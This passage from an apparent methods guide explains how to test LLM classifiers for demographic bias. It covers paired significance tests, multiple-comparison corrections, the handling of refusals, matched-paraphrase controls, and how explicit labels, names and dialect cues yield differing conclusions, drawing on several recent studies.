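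With 300 texts in the same proportions, there are 24 breaks and 6 fixes, and p is about 0.001, so the 6-point drop is now very unlikely to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy change is roughly −9.5 to −2.5 points. This is more useful than the p-value because it shows how large the effect might be.

The test has to be paired because both accuracies come from the same texts. A researcher who treated them as coming from two separate samples of 300 would get p ≈ 0.08 and might conclude that there was no difference. The unpaired test allows for one sample containing harder texts by chance, which can't happen here.

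A common shortcut approximates the coin-toss probabilities with a normal curve. *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025), which uses McNemar's test on pairs of texts that differ only in social attributes, gives the formula Z = (b − c) / √(b + c), where b and c are the two counts. For counts of 8 and 2, p ≈ 0.06, about half the exact value. With so few changed labels, the exact test is better and no harder to run.

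Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that the exact test remains valid even if the model's answers vary from run to run, as long as the texts are independent and each version gets one answer. Thirty runs of the same text don't count as thirty independent texts, so the repeats should first be combined into one result per text, for example by majority vote. Labels for several characters in one story may not be independent either, because an edit that confuses the model about one character may confuse it about the others.

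For "man", with 10 breaks and 10 fixes, the test gives p = 1, so there's no sign of a net change in accuracy. The 20 flips could still be harmful.

The right test of whether the classifier treats men and women differently compares the "woman" version of each text directly with the "man" version. A significant result for "woman" but not for "man", as in the example with 300 texts, doesn't establish a difference between them. To run the direct test, a researcher has to keep the label of every version of every text. The example gives only totals, and the result depends on how many of the same texts the two words affect. If they affect the same texts as far as possible, 24 labels are right only with "man" and 6 only with "woman", so p is about 0.001. If they affect entirely different texts, the counts are 54 and 36, and p is about 0.07.

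#### Testing many identities

If no descriptor had any effect, the chance of at least one false alarm in nineteen independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For nineteen tests, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 19 ≈ 0.0026, and the result for "woman" with 300 texts still passes. For the 57 comparisons in the short-story experiment, it drops to 0.0009, and the same result would narrowly fail. The nineteen tests aren't independent, since they all use the same unedited texts, but the correction doesn't require independence.

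Bonferroni is strict, and with hundreds of tests it misses many real effects. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), which ran 330 tests on 11 models, uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead. This procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with a threshold of 0.05 × k / 330. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, as do all smaller ones. The procedure aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%, while Bonferroni aims to avoid even one. Benjamini-Hochberg is reasonable for picking identities to study further, but Bonferroni is better suited to a claim that a system disadvantages one particular group.

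When correcting for multiple comparisons, the researcher has to count every test, including those the paper doesn't report. Testing nineteen identities and reporting only the worst result, at p = 0.03, is the same mistake as not correcting at all.

A difference between groups can be small even when its p-value is very low. Czarnowska and colleagues found only small differences between nationalities in sentiment classification, yet for one classifier the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁴.

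### Refusals and unusable answers

An LLM may decline to label a text, ask a question instead, or write a paragraph that contains none of the permitted labels. Leaving these cases out can change the sign of a result. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 texts correctly, and inserting "disabled" makes it refuse 20 of the 100, ten that it had labelled correctly and ten that it hadn't. The other labels stay the same. It is now right on 70 of the 80 texts it answers, or 87.5%, so accuracy seems to have risen by 7.5 points, although it has fallen by 10 points as a share of all the texts.

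Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, separate the parts of such a result. They asked LLMs to infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names, a task that LLMs often refuse, and reported three figures:

coverage = usable labels / all texts

conditional accuracy = correct labels / usable labels

total accuracy = coverage × conditional accuracy

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest conditional accuracy in the comparison, 89.3%. But it labelled only 50.5% of the voters, so its total accuracy was the lowest, 45.1%. Its apparent advantage came from leaving out the harder names. On the voters that Haiku did label, a specialised name classifier was right 90.0% of the time.

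Researchers can use the same three figures for inserted descriptors, as long as they report them for each group. Refusals vary between groups. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often refused harmful requests more when the target was a historically marginalised group, such as transgender people. In Pipal and colleagues' data, Haiku answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. Partly for this reason, its labels put the average age gap between White and Black voters at about 10 years, when the true gap was 4.3.

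A refusal should have its own category, separate from an answer such as "neutral", which may be correct if the instructions allow it for texts with too little information. A change from "high" to a refusal then counts towards the flip rate, and McNemar's test can compare the number of texts that the model refused only with "disabled" with the number it refused only with "able-bodied". Whether a refusal should count as a false positive depends on how the classifier is used. If a website holds back every comment without a label, refusing to label a harmless comment about Muslims delays it just as a false alarm would.

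Answers are usually unparseable because of their format. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) accepts any answer that exactly matches a permitted label and passes the rest to a second LLM, which extracts the intended label or marks the answer as refused or unclear. It leaves refused and unclear answers out of the bias figures but reports how often they occur, which shows whether a model refuses more when the text mentions a group. *Dialect vs Demographics* also counts requests for clarification as refusals, since the model hasn't done the task. Human reviewers checked a sample of the automatic decisions and found that none of the answers marked as refusals had complied.

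A researcher who leaves out a missing answer must also leave out the other version of that text, as Bellibatlu and colleagues do, so that both groups still have the same texts. When very few answers are missing, leaving them out makes no practical difference. *EQUITRIAGE*, for example, had five unparseable answers among more than 374,000. When more are missing, a quick check is to count every missing answer as right for one group and wrong for the other, and then the reverse. If the same group does worse both times, the missing answers can't explain the gap.

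## Separating the effect of identity from the effect of rewording

Rewording a question can change a model's answer almost as often as changing the patient's gender does, so a high flip rate after a gender swap doesn't by itself show that the model treats men and women differently. *Compared to What?* measured both effects on 919 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, after removing questions where gender matters medically. An 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions when the patient's gender was swapped, and on 14.1% when one sentence of the original question was paraphrased and the gender stayed the same.

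The gender swap changed about 137 answers and the paraphrases changed about 130, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.27). Without the paraphrases for comparison, a reader would probably have attributed all 137 changes to gender. A 70-billion-parameter version of the model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. That difference was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04) but only 1.4 points.

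### Why any edit can change the label

A model computes its answer from every token in the prompt. Replacing "he" with "she" changes a patient's gender, but it also changes how common the words are and perhaps how natural the sentence sounds. If two labels had nearly equal scores, any of these changes could alter which one the model outputs.

Statisticians call a change that can be made in several ways a compound treatment. Losing ten kilos, for instance, has no single effect, because the effect depends on whether someone took up running or fell ill. Similarly, a researcher can describe a patient as female by writing "patient gender: female" or by changing the pronouns, and a model may react differently to each.

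*Compared to What?* takes three possible remedies from the causal inference literature. Researchers can define the edit so narrowly that only one version of it exists, repeat it in many wordings and show that the effect stays the same, or estimate the average effect across versions. *Compared to What?* uses the third remedy. It measures how much harmless rewording changes the output, and counts an identity effect only if it is larger than the effect of rewording.

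In a pilot with four invented patients, Bellibatlu and colleagues accidentally varied the wording of the prompts along with the patients' identities. They had to resend one prompt for the reference version of each patient, and they added an explanation that the cases were synthetic, which the other versions lacked. The model's advice on whether to be cautious with controlled drugs differed from the reference in three of the four cases for a Black woman on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes), and in three of four for a patient with limited English. These were the only two results in the pilot that looked like real demographic effects, and the researchers had to discard both because the added explanation could have caused them.

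### A paraphrase of the same size

The procedure in *Compared to What?* has four steps.

1. For each text, calculate what share of the tokens the demographic edit changes.
2. Have an LLM paraphrase the original text so that the meaning stays the same and about the same share of tokens changes.
3. Run the classifier on the original, the demographic version and the paraphrase.
4. Test whether the output changed more after the demographic edit than after the paraphrase.

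For measures that exist for each text, such as Jensen-Shannon divergence, the last step uses the difference

Δᵢ = d(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − d(xᵢ, xᵢ″)

where d is the measure of change, xᵢ is the original text, xᵢ′ the demographic version and xᵢ″ the paraphrase. A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the average of Δᵢ is above zero. The flip rate exists only for a whole set of texts, so the researchers resampled the texts 1,000 times and counted how often the demographic edit's flip rate failed to exceed the paraphrase's.

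One text is a Reddit post by a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the post's 58 tokens. The paraphrase also changes one, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache". GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases, with up to 50 attempts at each and feedback on how many tokens it had changed. If no attempt came within half a percentage point of the target percentage of changed tokens, the researchers used the closest attempt below the target.

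The control paraphrase has to match the identity edit in size because larger edits change more answers. In one study, increasing the share of paraphrased tokens from 5% to 60% raised a small Llama model's flip rate from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. A one-word gender swap would look harmless compared with a paraphrase of half the text, whatever its real effect. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make with insertions. If an LLM adds a disability to a story and also rewrites three sentences, a one-word paraphrase is far too weak a control.

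### Triage questions and biographies

The main experiment used 100 patient descriptions from MedPerturb, a dataset of health questions from Reddit and cancer summaries written by GPT-4. Two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a doctor, and whether they needed tests or a referral. An earlier analysis of the same data concluded that gender and writing style affected models more than they affected human experts.

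The researchers tested four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") and adding colourful language ("really", exclamation marks). They compared each edit with the matched paraphrase on three questions, two models and five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for multiple tests, all for colourful language on the smaller model. Swapping the gender never raised the flip rate more than one point above the paraphrase's, and removing it often changed slightly fewer answers than paraphrasing did.

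The control matched the gender edits much more closely than the style edits. Of the 200 paraphrases matched to gender edits, 196 were within the half-point tolerance. The style edits often changed more than half of the text, and most paraphrases meant to match edits this large changed too little. This made it easier for the style edits to have a larger effect than the control, so the significant results for colourful language are a little less reliable than they appear.

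The same procedure did find the gender effect in the biographies of professors and nurses from the previous section. The effect was about −0.5 log-odds in a smaller Qwen model too, and again it rarely changed the label. The design controls for rewording particularly well because half of the biographies changed from male to female and half from female to male. If editing of any kind made "professor" less likely, the two halves would shift in opposite directions on the gender scale, and the shifts would cancel out.

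Two further checks on the Llama models used edits whose effects were almost certain in advance. In the first, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and then asked "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time and the larger one 96%, which was 84 and 96 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. In the second, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older. On the smaller model, one of the five measures was barely significant (p = 0.046) and the other four were not significant. The procedure therefore passes both checks, though almost any method would detect an effect as large as 84 points.

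### Repeated runs and an irrelevant sentence

An easier control is to run the unedited prompt again. This measures randomness in the model's answers but not the model's sensitivity to wording. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Gemini-3-Flash gave a different urgency level in about 0.4% of repeated runs and in 11.7% of gender-swapped pairs. Randomness can't explain that gap, but rewording alone might explain much of it.

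*Compared to What?* also applied this control to the triage questions, with ten answers to each prompt. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed significantly more change than repeated runs did. But 12 of those 14 were no longer significant when compared with the matched paraphrase, including the gender swap on two questions for the larger model. Part of that drop may come from differences between the tests, because the comparison with repeated runs used sampled answers and a different statistic.

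The amount of randomness also varies so much that a figure from one audit is of little use in another. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested six models acting as clinical agents and found that the share of repeated runs that disagreed ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Within a single model, the share was 2.2% for the decision to send a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. Setting the temperature to 0 removed the disagreement in three of four models they ran on their own computer, but not in one they reached through a company's servers.

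Repeated runs can also mislead if they use different random draws while the comparisons between patients use the same ones. Many systems accept a seed, a number that fixes these draws. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to rate patients' pain and choose a painkiller while varying only race and sex. With race and sex stated, Google's Gemma 3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9% of repeated runs with new seeds, but in only 5.7% of comparisons between a White man and another patient when both runs used the same seed. When the two runs used different seeds, the 5.7% figure rose to 19.3%, close to the rate for repeated runs, so the lower figure doesn't show that the model was steadier across patients than across repeats.

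Another control is to add a fixed, irrelevant sentence. For the triage questions, this was "A family member came with me to the appointment." Both style edits had larger effects than this control on several questions, mostly because they changed far more of the text than the added sentence did. The gender edits didn't have a larger effect than the control. Truly irrelevant sentences are hard to find, though. A patient who brings a relative may be more seriously ill, and that might reasonably affect a model's output.

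### Which measures detect a small effect

A test may find no effect because its measure is insensitive. To check for this, *Compared to What?* added artificial effects of known size and random noise to the real log-odds of the Llama models' answers, and ran each combination 1,000 times.

Jensen-Shannon divergence and a related measure, Kullback-Leibler divergence, usually detected effects of moderate size. In the same conditions, the flip rate, mutual information and the phi coefficient often had detection rates little higher than their false-alarm rate of about 5%. Mutual information and phi measure how closely the answers before and after an edit agree. When a model answered "yes" for 99 of 100 patients, these two measures detected nothing at any effect size, because the answers had almost no variation. With no effect present and some noise, the tests gave false alarms 4.3% of the time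 on average, which is about right for a 5% threshold.

The size of the advantage depends partly on the simulation's design. It used exact probabilities for the divergences, but for the other measures it drew yes-or-no answers at random from those probabilities, which adds noise. Still, the real data show a similar pattern. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate for the smaller Qwen model was no longer significant (p = 0.09), but the divergences and the regression coefficient were.

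The artificial effects were as likely to push an answer towards "yes" as towards "no". The simulation therefore doesn't show how well these measures detect an effect that always pushes answers in the same direction, which is usually what people mean by bias.

### Decisions about loans, visas and jobs

In an influential earlier experiment, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) studied Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had a language model write questions about decisions such as whether to approve a loan, issue a visa or make a job offer, and kept 70 after checking them by hand. "Yes" was always the good outcome for the person concerned. Each question had blanks for age, race and gender, and they filled these with every combination of nine ages from 20 to 100, five races and three genders, making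 9,450 prompts.

A regression on the log-odds of "yes" for each prompt estimated the effect of each attribute relative to a 60-year-old white man, and let that effect vary between questions. The estimated effect is called the discrimination score, and a positive score favours the group. A score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over the reference, and it disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when names conveyed these identities. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that training meant to counter racism and sexism may have overgeneralised, though they did not test this.

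They also rewrote all the questions in other styles, for example as a bulleted list, with emotional language, or with typing errors. The direction of the effects stayed the same, but emotional language made them larger and the list format made them smaller. This suggests that the effects didn't depend on one particular phrasing of the question. But because the reference and the other profiles both appeared in the new style, the check doesn't measure how far a rewording would move the answer if the person's identity stayed the same.

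*Compared to What?* made that comparison on the two Llama 3.1 models. The researchers started from the 60-year-old white man and changed one attribute at a time, which gave 14 contrasts: two for gender, four for race and eight for age. For each contrast and each of the 70 questions, they made a paraphrase of matching size.

The raw effects looked similar to those in Claude 2.0. On the larger model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, and "non-binary" raised it by 0.70. An age of 100 lowered it by 0.72. But none of the 14 contrasts significantly exceeded the effect of paraphrasing on either model. The lowest p-value was 0.007, above the corrected threshold of 0.0036.

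The paper says this doesn't contradict the original result, because it concerns different models. The two results also needn't conflict because the analyses measured different things. Tamkin and colleagues averaged signed shifts, while the reanalysis tested whether identity changed the answers more than a paraphrase did, in either direction. Suppose "Black" raises the log-odds by 1 in all 70 questions, while the paraphrase raises them by 1 in half the questions and lowers them by 1 in the other half. Their divergences could be about the same, but the average shift would be +1 for "Black" and zero for the paraphrase. The reanalysis can't rule this out because it gives no signed average for the paraphrases.

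Divergence also gives little weight to changes near certainty. For example, a shift of one log-odds unit raises a probability of 95% to only 98%. Tamkin and colleagues chose log-odds partly to avoid this.

Another result is hard to explain by wording alone. When the researchers added a statement that the law forbids considering protected characteristics, the average discrimination score fell to about 0.15, while the decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones. There is no obvious reason why a warning about discrimination would remove a general sensitivity to phrasing, so it seems more likely that Claude 2.0 was responding at least partly to the identities themselves.

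### When the effect always has the same direction

Changing the identity in a text can harm a group even if it flips no more decisions than rewording does. Suppose a lender's model changes 15 of 100 decisions when the applicant is described as a woman, all of them from "approve" to "reject". A paraphrase also changes 15, eight one way and seven the other. The flip rates are identical, so comparing them reveals no difference. But describing the applicants as women leads to 15 fewer approvals, while the paraphrase changes the total by only one. If gender had no effect, it would be extremely unlikely for all 15 changes to go in the same direction (p ≈ 0.00006).

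In hiring systems, sensitivity to wording and unequal outcomes can occur together. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. Changing a first name to suggest a different race or gender pushed a résumé out of the top five 46% of the time on average. For comparison, they replaced names with others from the same group, swapped ten characters to imitate typing errors, and replaced line breaks with spaces. The models were sometimes about as sensitive to these changes.

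The models' selections still favoured particular groups. Among the top tenth of résumés, White women were the largest of four groups in 48% of cases with Cohere's model, and Black men were the largest in 4%. With Mistral's model, White men were the largest group in 73% of cases and White women in 5%. A small disadvantage tied to a name adds up because the name goes on every application its owner sends, whereas anyone can make a typing error and correct it before the next application.

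Rewording can also shift results in a consistent direction, so a consistent shift doesn't prove that identity had an effect. *Compared to What?* repeated an older experiment in which GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, decided whether to give patients pain relief. Five of 28 comparisons between groups were significant after correction, and in three of those five the model refused Asian men more often. But paraphrasing also shifted the average probability of refusal in all 28 comparisons, and 18 of those shifts were significant after correction. When the paper directly compared the effect of changing White patients to Asian ones with the effect of a matched paraphrase, the difference was not significant (p = 0.43).

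The signed effect of inserting "woman" therefore needs comparing with the signed effect of a paraphrase, or better, with that of inserting "man".

A consistent difference between groups can still be too small to matter. In the pain experiment, models rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients' in 15 of 17 configurations when the text stated race, but the median difference was only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 10. Young and Matthews call a shift of this size clinically negligible. They also warn that the 15 results aren't independent, because models trained on similar data may share the same tendencies.

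### What a null result leaves open

A paraphrase may change the meaning slightly. The "fairly intense ache" in the Reddit post sounds a little worse than the "somewhat intense" one, and a triage model might be right to treat them differently. Such changes increase the effect measured in the paraphrase control, which makes a real identity effect harder to detect. Clinicians could read the paraphrases to determine how often this happens.

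Matching the number of changed tokens also treats all words as equally important. Replacing "woman" with "man" and replacing "chest" with "arm" each change one token, but the second replacement could change the diagnosis. Several paraphrases of each text, with changes in different places, would give a better idea of how much the classifier's output normally varies with rewording than a single paraphrase would.

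Sample size also limits what these comparisons can detect. If a gender swap and a paraphrase each changed about 10% of the answers for 100 patients, independently of each other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be roughly plus or minus 8 points. The comparison on the diagnosis questions was more precise because it used 919 texts, but the published p-value still implies an interval from about −2 to +3 points, so gender could have added 3 points to the flip rate. Under the formula that Bellibatlu and colleagues derived for two labels, a 3-point excess could come from a shift of about 17 points in the probability of a label (0.17² ≈ 0.03). This conversion is only a rough guide because the diagnosis questions had more than two options.

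Showing that an effect is small requires a different test. The researcher chooses the largest difference too small to matter, called the equivalence margin, and checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin of zero. Young and Matthews used a margin of one point for pain ratings, and all 574 differences passed. They admit that one point is generous, so they also tried a margin of a quarter of a point on 50 cases written by a clinician, and 237 of 238 differences passed.

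Their evidence for opioids was much weaker. In the part of the study with only six cases, no difference between groups was significant, but the data couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. They describe this result as an absence of evidence. The null results in *Compared to What?* would be more informative if the paper also reported the size of the differences it couldn't exclude, because readers could then see how large an identity effect the data still allow.

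### Variation within groups and between groups

Another approach varies the text within each group as well as between groups. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed this for long answers, such as career advice, in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*. They write several versions of a question for each group, for example with ten male names and ten female names, and collect an answer to each. To compare two answers, an LLM splits each into separate claims and checks which ones the other answer supports. The similarity of the two answers is the share of all their claims that are supported.

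If gender makes no difference, an answer about a man should be as similar to an answer about a woman as to an answer about another man. The test statistic is

t = (mean similarity between groups − mean similarity within groups) / √(σ_b²/N_b + σ_w²/N_w)

where σ_b² and σ_w² are the variances of the similarities between and within groups, and N_b and N_w are the numbers of pairs. A clearly negative value means that the groups get different answers. The share of questions with a significant difference ranged from 5% for gender in Claude 3 Sonnet to 37% for race in Mistral 7B. With a 5% threshold, 5% is what a model with no gender effect would be expected to show.

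The higher figures may be too high because the test treats pairs of answers as independent. Ten answers per group make 100 pairs between groups and 90 within them, but all of these pairs come from only 20 answers. Shuffling the answers between the groups many times and recalculating the statistic each time would avoid this problem. In one validation example, the woman was a recent graduate and the man had over ten years of work experience, so a method could succeed by detecting the difference in experience rather than gender.

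The idea also works for labels if two answers count as similar when their labels match. With two labels, the extra disagreement between groups is then δ², the same small quantity that an identity effect adds to the flip rate, and it doesn't show which group gets a given label more often. For a classifier, it's therefore better to compare the groups' average labels directly, while still using the variation within each group as a baseline. A researcher could insert "a Jewish person", "someone who is Jewish" and similar phrases, do the same for "Christian", and check whether the gap between the two groups' averages is large compared with the spread among phrases for the same group.

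Even two versions per group can prevent a mistake. When Young and Matthews used two names per group instead of stated identities, Gemma 3 rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of White men. On average, the other patients' ratings were 0.13 points higher than those of the White man called Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than those of the one called Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the experiment, the effect of his name could have looked like a bias against White men.

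## Why explicit labels, names and dialect can give different results

Using several phrases for each group averages out the quirks of any one phrase, but not a quirk they all share, such as when writers rarely mention the group. A US business reporter who writes "a CEO" often leaves readers to picture a White man, but may well specify "a Black CEO" or "a female CEO" for other people. In this kind of text, Black people and women are marked groups, meaning that writers usually name the group when they mention a member, while White people and men are unmarked. "A White CEO" is grammatical, but a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned race.

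Language models learn from text with these habits, so replacing "a Black CEO" with "a White CEO" changes the race and also turns a familiar kind of phrase into an unusual one.

### Text labelled White

This second change may explain a strange result in sentiment classification, where the model labels a text as negative, neutral or positive. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) filled three sets of templates with descriptors for six groups: American Indian, Asian, African American, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White.

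They fine-tuned models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families on labelled sentences and repeated the training five times. For each group, they computed two false positive rate gaps relative to the average group. One gap covers positive or neutral sentences that the model labels negative, and the other covers negative or neutral sentences that it labels positive. The results for White were as follows.

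| Templates | Example | Wrongly labelled negative | Wrongly labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| General statements | "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage." | More often than average in most models | Less often in all models |
| Job descriptions from Wikipedia | "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons" | More often in RoBERTa and Llama 2, near average in the others | Less often in all models |
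| Descriptions of people | "___ was a pimp" | More often in many models, by a smaller margin | Less often in many models |

Taken at face value, the results suggested that the models were biased against White people. To check whether the extra training caused this, Kohankhaki and colleagues also gave the general statements to six models as ordinary prompts. Those results were noisier but mostly in the same direction.

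They believe the models make more mistakes on the sentences about White people because the templates state that a person is White, which ordinary text leaves unstated, so these sentences look unlike anything in the training data. They don't believe the gaps reflect a real prejudice. Two other unmarked groups, heterosexual people and men, showed a similar pattern, although the gaps for men were less often significant.

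This cause is a hypothesis, as Kohankhaki and colleagues acknowledge, and I think the evidence for it is mixed. Unfamiliar phrases should produce more errors, but it isn't clear why those errors should lean towards "negative". African Americans are a marked group, yet text about them often showed the same pattern of gaps. If the pattern comes from an artifact for one group and prejudice for the other, we can't distinguish the two using the templates. Naming an unmarked group also doesn't always reduce accuracy, since "a Caucasian person" slightly raised it in the short stories.

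Some of the template labels are also doubtful. Many Americans associate "White heritage" with white nationalism, so a careful reader might not call "a splendid show of White heritage" positive. That would make it an asymmetric counterfactual. The job descriptions avoid this problem, and they provide the weakest evidence that models misread White text as negative. The only remaining gap there is that models wrongly labeled the White versions positive less often than the average group's versions. This could mean that models rate a job description slightly more positively when it mentions a minority.

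A direct test of the hypothesis would be to train a language model from scratch on text that states race as consistently for White people as for everyone else, and repeat the measurements. Kohankhaki and colleagues leave this to future work because of the cost. A cheaper test would use texts in which stating that someone is White is normal, such as US medical notes that begin "a 54-year-old White man". If unfamiliarity is the cause, the gap should be smaller in these texts. Researchers could also calculate the probability a model assigns to each phrase and check whether errors increase as that probability falls.

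Newer models may be less affected. Averaged over the three sets of templates, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of text wrongly labelled negative was 0.207 for Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) and 0.020 for Llama 3 (8 billion). Both models are old and small by the standards of late 2026.

#### Unlabelled text as a baseline

Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest testing "a CEO" alongside "a White CEO" to isolate the effect of the label. But "a CEO" can refer to people of any race, so researchers would also need to know which group the model assumes by default.

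Suppose a classifier wrongly rates 5% of sentences about "a CEO" as negative, compared with 12% for "a White CEO" and 12% for "a Black CEO". Mentioning either race raises the error rate by the same 7 points. If the model treats an unlabelled CEO as White, those 7 points are the effect of stating "White". Stating "Black" may have a smaller effect, because "a Black CEO" is a more familiar phrase. Some of the 7-point increase for Black CEOs could then be due to race itself, so subtracting the increase for White CEOs wouldn't show that race has no effect.

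### Four ways to signal the same group

Explicit labels are only one kind of cue. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues signalled a user's race or gender to LLMs in four ways and compared the answers (*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, 2026).

| Cue | Example for a Black man |
|---|---|
| Explicit label | A note that the user is a Black male |
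| Name | A note that the user's name is Tyrone |
| Dialect (race only) | "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days." |
| Past conversation | An earlier chat between a Black man and a language model |

The dialect is African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which has its own consistent grammar. An LLM translated the requests, and a native speaker checked all 546 components of the translations and corrected 2.

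The users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether something that had happened to them was illegal. The right advice in these cases shouldn't depend on race or gender. The study used 14.8 million prompts in total and tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2. The questions had no answer key, so Tonneau and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. They could show that answers differed, but not which were better.

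#### Two checks on a measurement

The choice of cue can be treated as a question of construct validity, or whether a measurement captures what it is said to measure. Psychologists have long tested this by checking for convergent validity (different measures of the same thing agree) and discriminant validity (measures of different things differ).

For example, two bathroom scales should show about the same weight for Ann, and each should show a higher weight for her much heavier brother. If the two scales show different weights for Ann, but each shows the same weight for her and her brother, the readings depend more on the scale than on the person.

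To check cues in the same way, Tonneau and colleagues took the average answer to each prompt with a cue and subtracted the answer without one. They then correlated these shifts between pairs of cues. A correlation of 1 means two cues shift the answers in the same pattern across prompts.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Different lists of names for one race | 0.99 |
| Names and explicit labels for one race | 0.84 |
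| Past conversations and other cues for one race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues for one race | 0.49 |
| All different cues for one race | 0.66 |
| Black and White versions of one cue | 0.98 |

By these numbers, the cues fail both checks. Results from two cues for the same race agree less than results from the Black and White versions of a single cue, so the choice of cue affects the output more than the race it signals.

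The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because both shifts are measured from the same answer. In each run, a model answered a prompt once without a cue and 100 times per race with names from each list. If the names had no effect and the answers varied at random, averages over 100 names would be quite steady, so almost all the variation in the shifts would come from the single shared answer without a cue. The Black and White shifts would then have a correlation of 1 / (1 + 1/100), or about 0.99, which is what Tonneau and colleagues report for names. The same calculation gives roughly 0.9 for the explicit labels, which had about ten phrases per race, and the reported figure is 0.89. This doesn't prove that noise caused the high correlations, but using separate runs without a cue for each race would have ruled out that explanation.

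The low correlation for dialect is harder to explain this way. Dialect had only one version of each prompt, so by the same reasoning it would correlate with names at about 0.7 if neither had any effect. The actual correlation was 0.49, which suggests that dialect has its own effect on the answers.

Simple averages also support the main conclusion. In a set of repeated runs that varied the cue or left it out, GPT-5.2 advised seeing a doctor in 72% of cases under one condition and 92% under another. Average salary suggestions ranged from $81,700 to $93,600. By comparison, in the full experiment on health questions with GPT-5.2, the Black and White versions of any one cue differed by no more than about 8%.

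### When the disadvantaged group changes with the cue

A researcher who tests only one cue may therefore conclude that one group is disadvantaged, when a different cue would have pointed to the other group. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, one cue gave a ratio above 1 and another gave a ratio below 1, and their confidence intervals didn't overlap. Cues also disagreed in this way for gender in eight of the nine combinations.

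Some of these reversals are weak. In legal advice from Llama 3.1, the ratios ran from 0.950 to 1.000, so some cues showed a disadvantage for Black users and at least one showed essentially no difference. The reversal is clearer in GPT-5.2's legal advice, where the ratios ran from 0.959 to 1.024. Across all tasks and models, the ratios for race stayed between 0.92 and 1.08. The experiment was large enough to detect differences of a few percent.

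Tonneau and colleagues also found that a single cue would lead to a different conclusion from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The possible conclusions included "no difference", so not all of these cases are disagreements about which group is worse off. Lists of names rarely gave a different result from the majority, but they made up three of the seven or eight cues in each case, so they helped to determine what the majority was.

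Weeber and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence on accuracy. One of their tasks used posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault, with the forum's verdict as the correct answer. Accuracy tended to be higher for Black users than for White users when past conversations signalled race, but the order reversed when the prompt stated the user's race.

One study compared groups on 24 combinations of a task and a demographic attribute. Stating the identity in the user's message produced a significant difference between groups in 20 of them, while names in the system prompt did so in only one. Real past conversations, which the researchers consider the most natural cue, produced one in nine combinations. In seven of those nine, no other cue produced exactly the same differences between groups.

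Weeber and colleagues nevertheless report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, far above most of those in the table. One likely reason is that they correlated the answers themselves instead of the shifts. A question about chest pain will usually get a "yes" and a question about a mild cold a "no", whatever the cue, and this alone makes the answers correlate strongly. The correlation can therefore be high even if the small gaps between groups differ from cue to cue.

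#### Names and dialect in text that a model labels

The largest reversal comes from *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), which tested 19 LLMs on text labelling. The models read short self-introductions such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." and answered yes-or-no questions about the speaker or the text. One experiment varied only the speaker's first name. The other presented the same content in Standard American English or AAVE.

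| Question | Black name compared with White name | AAVE compared with Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Is the speaker hireable? | +3.1 points | −30.5 points |
| Is the speaker self-disciplined? | −6.0 points | −14.8 points |
| Is the speaker educated? | −2.0 points | −68.8 points |
| Is the tone professional? | −0.9 points | −77.4 points |

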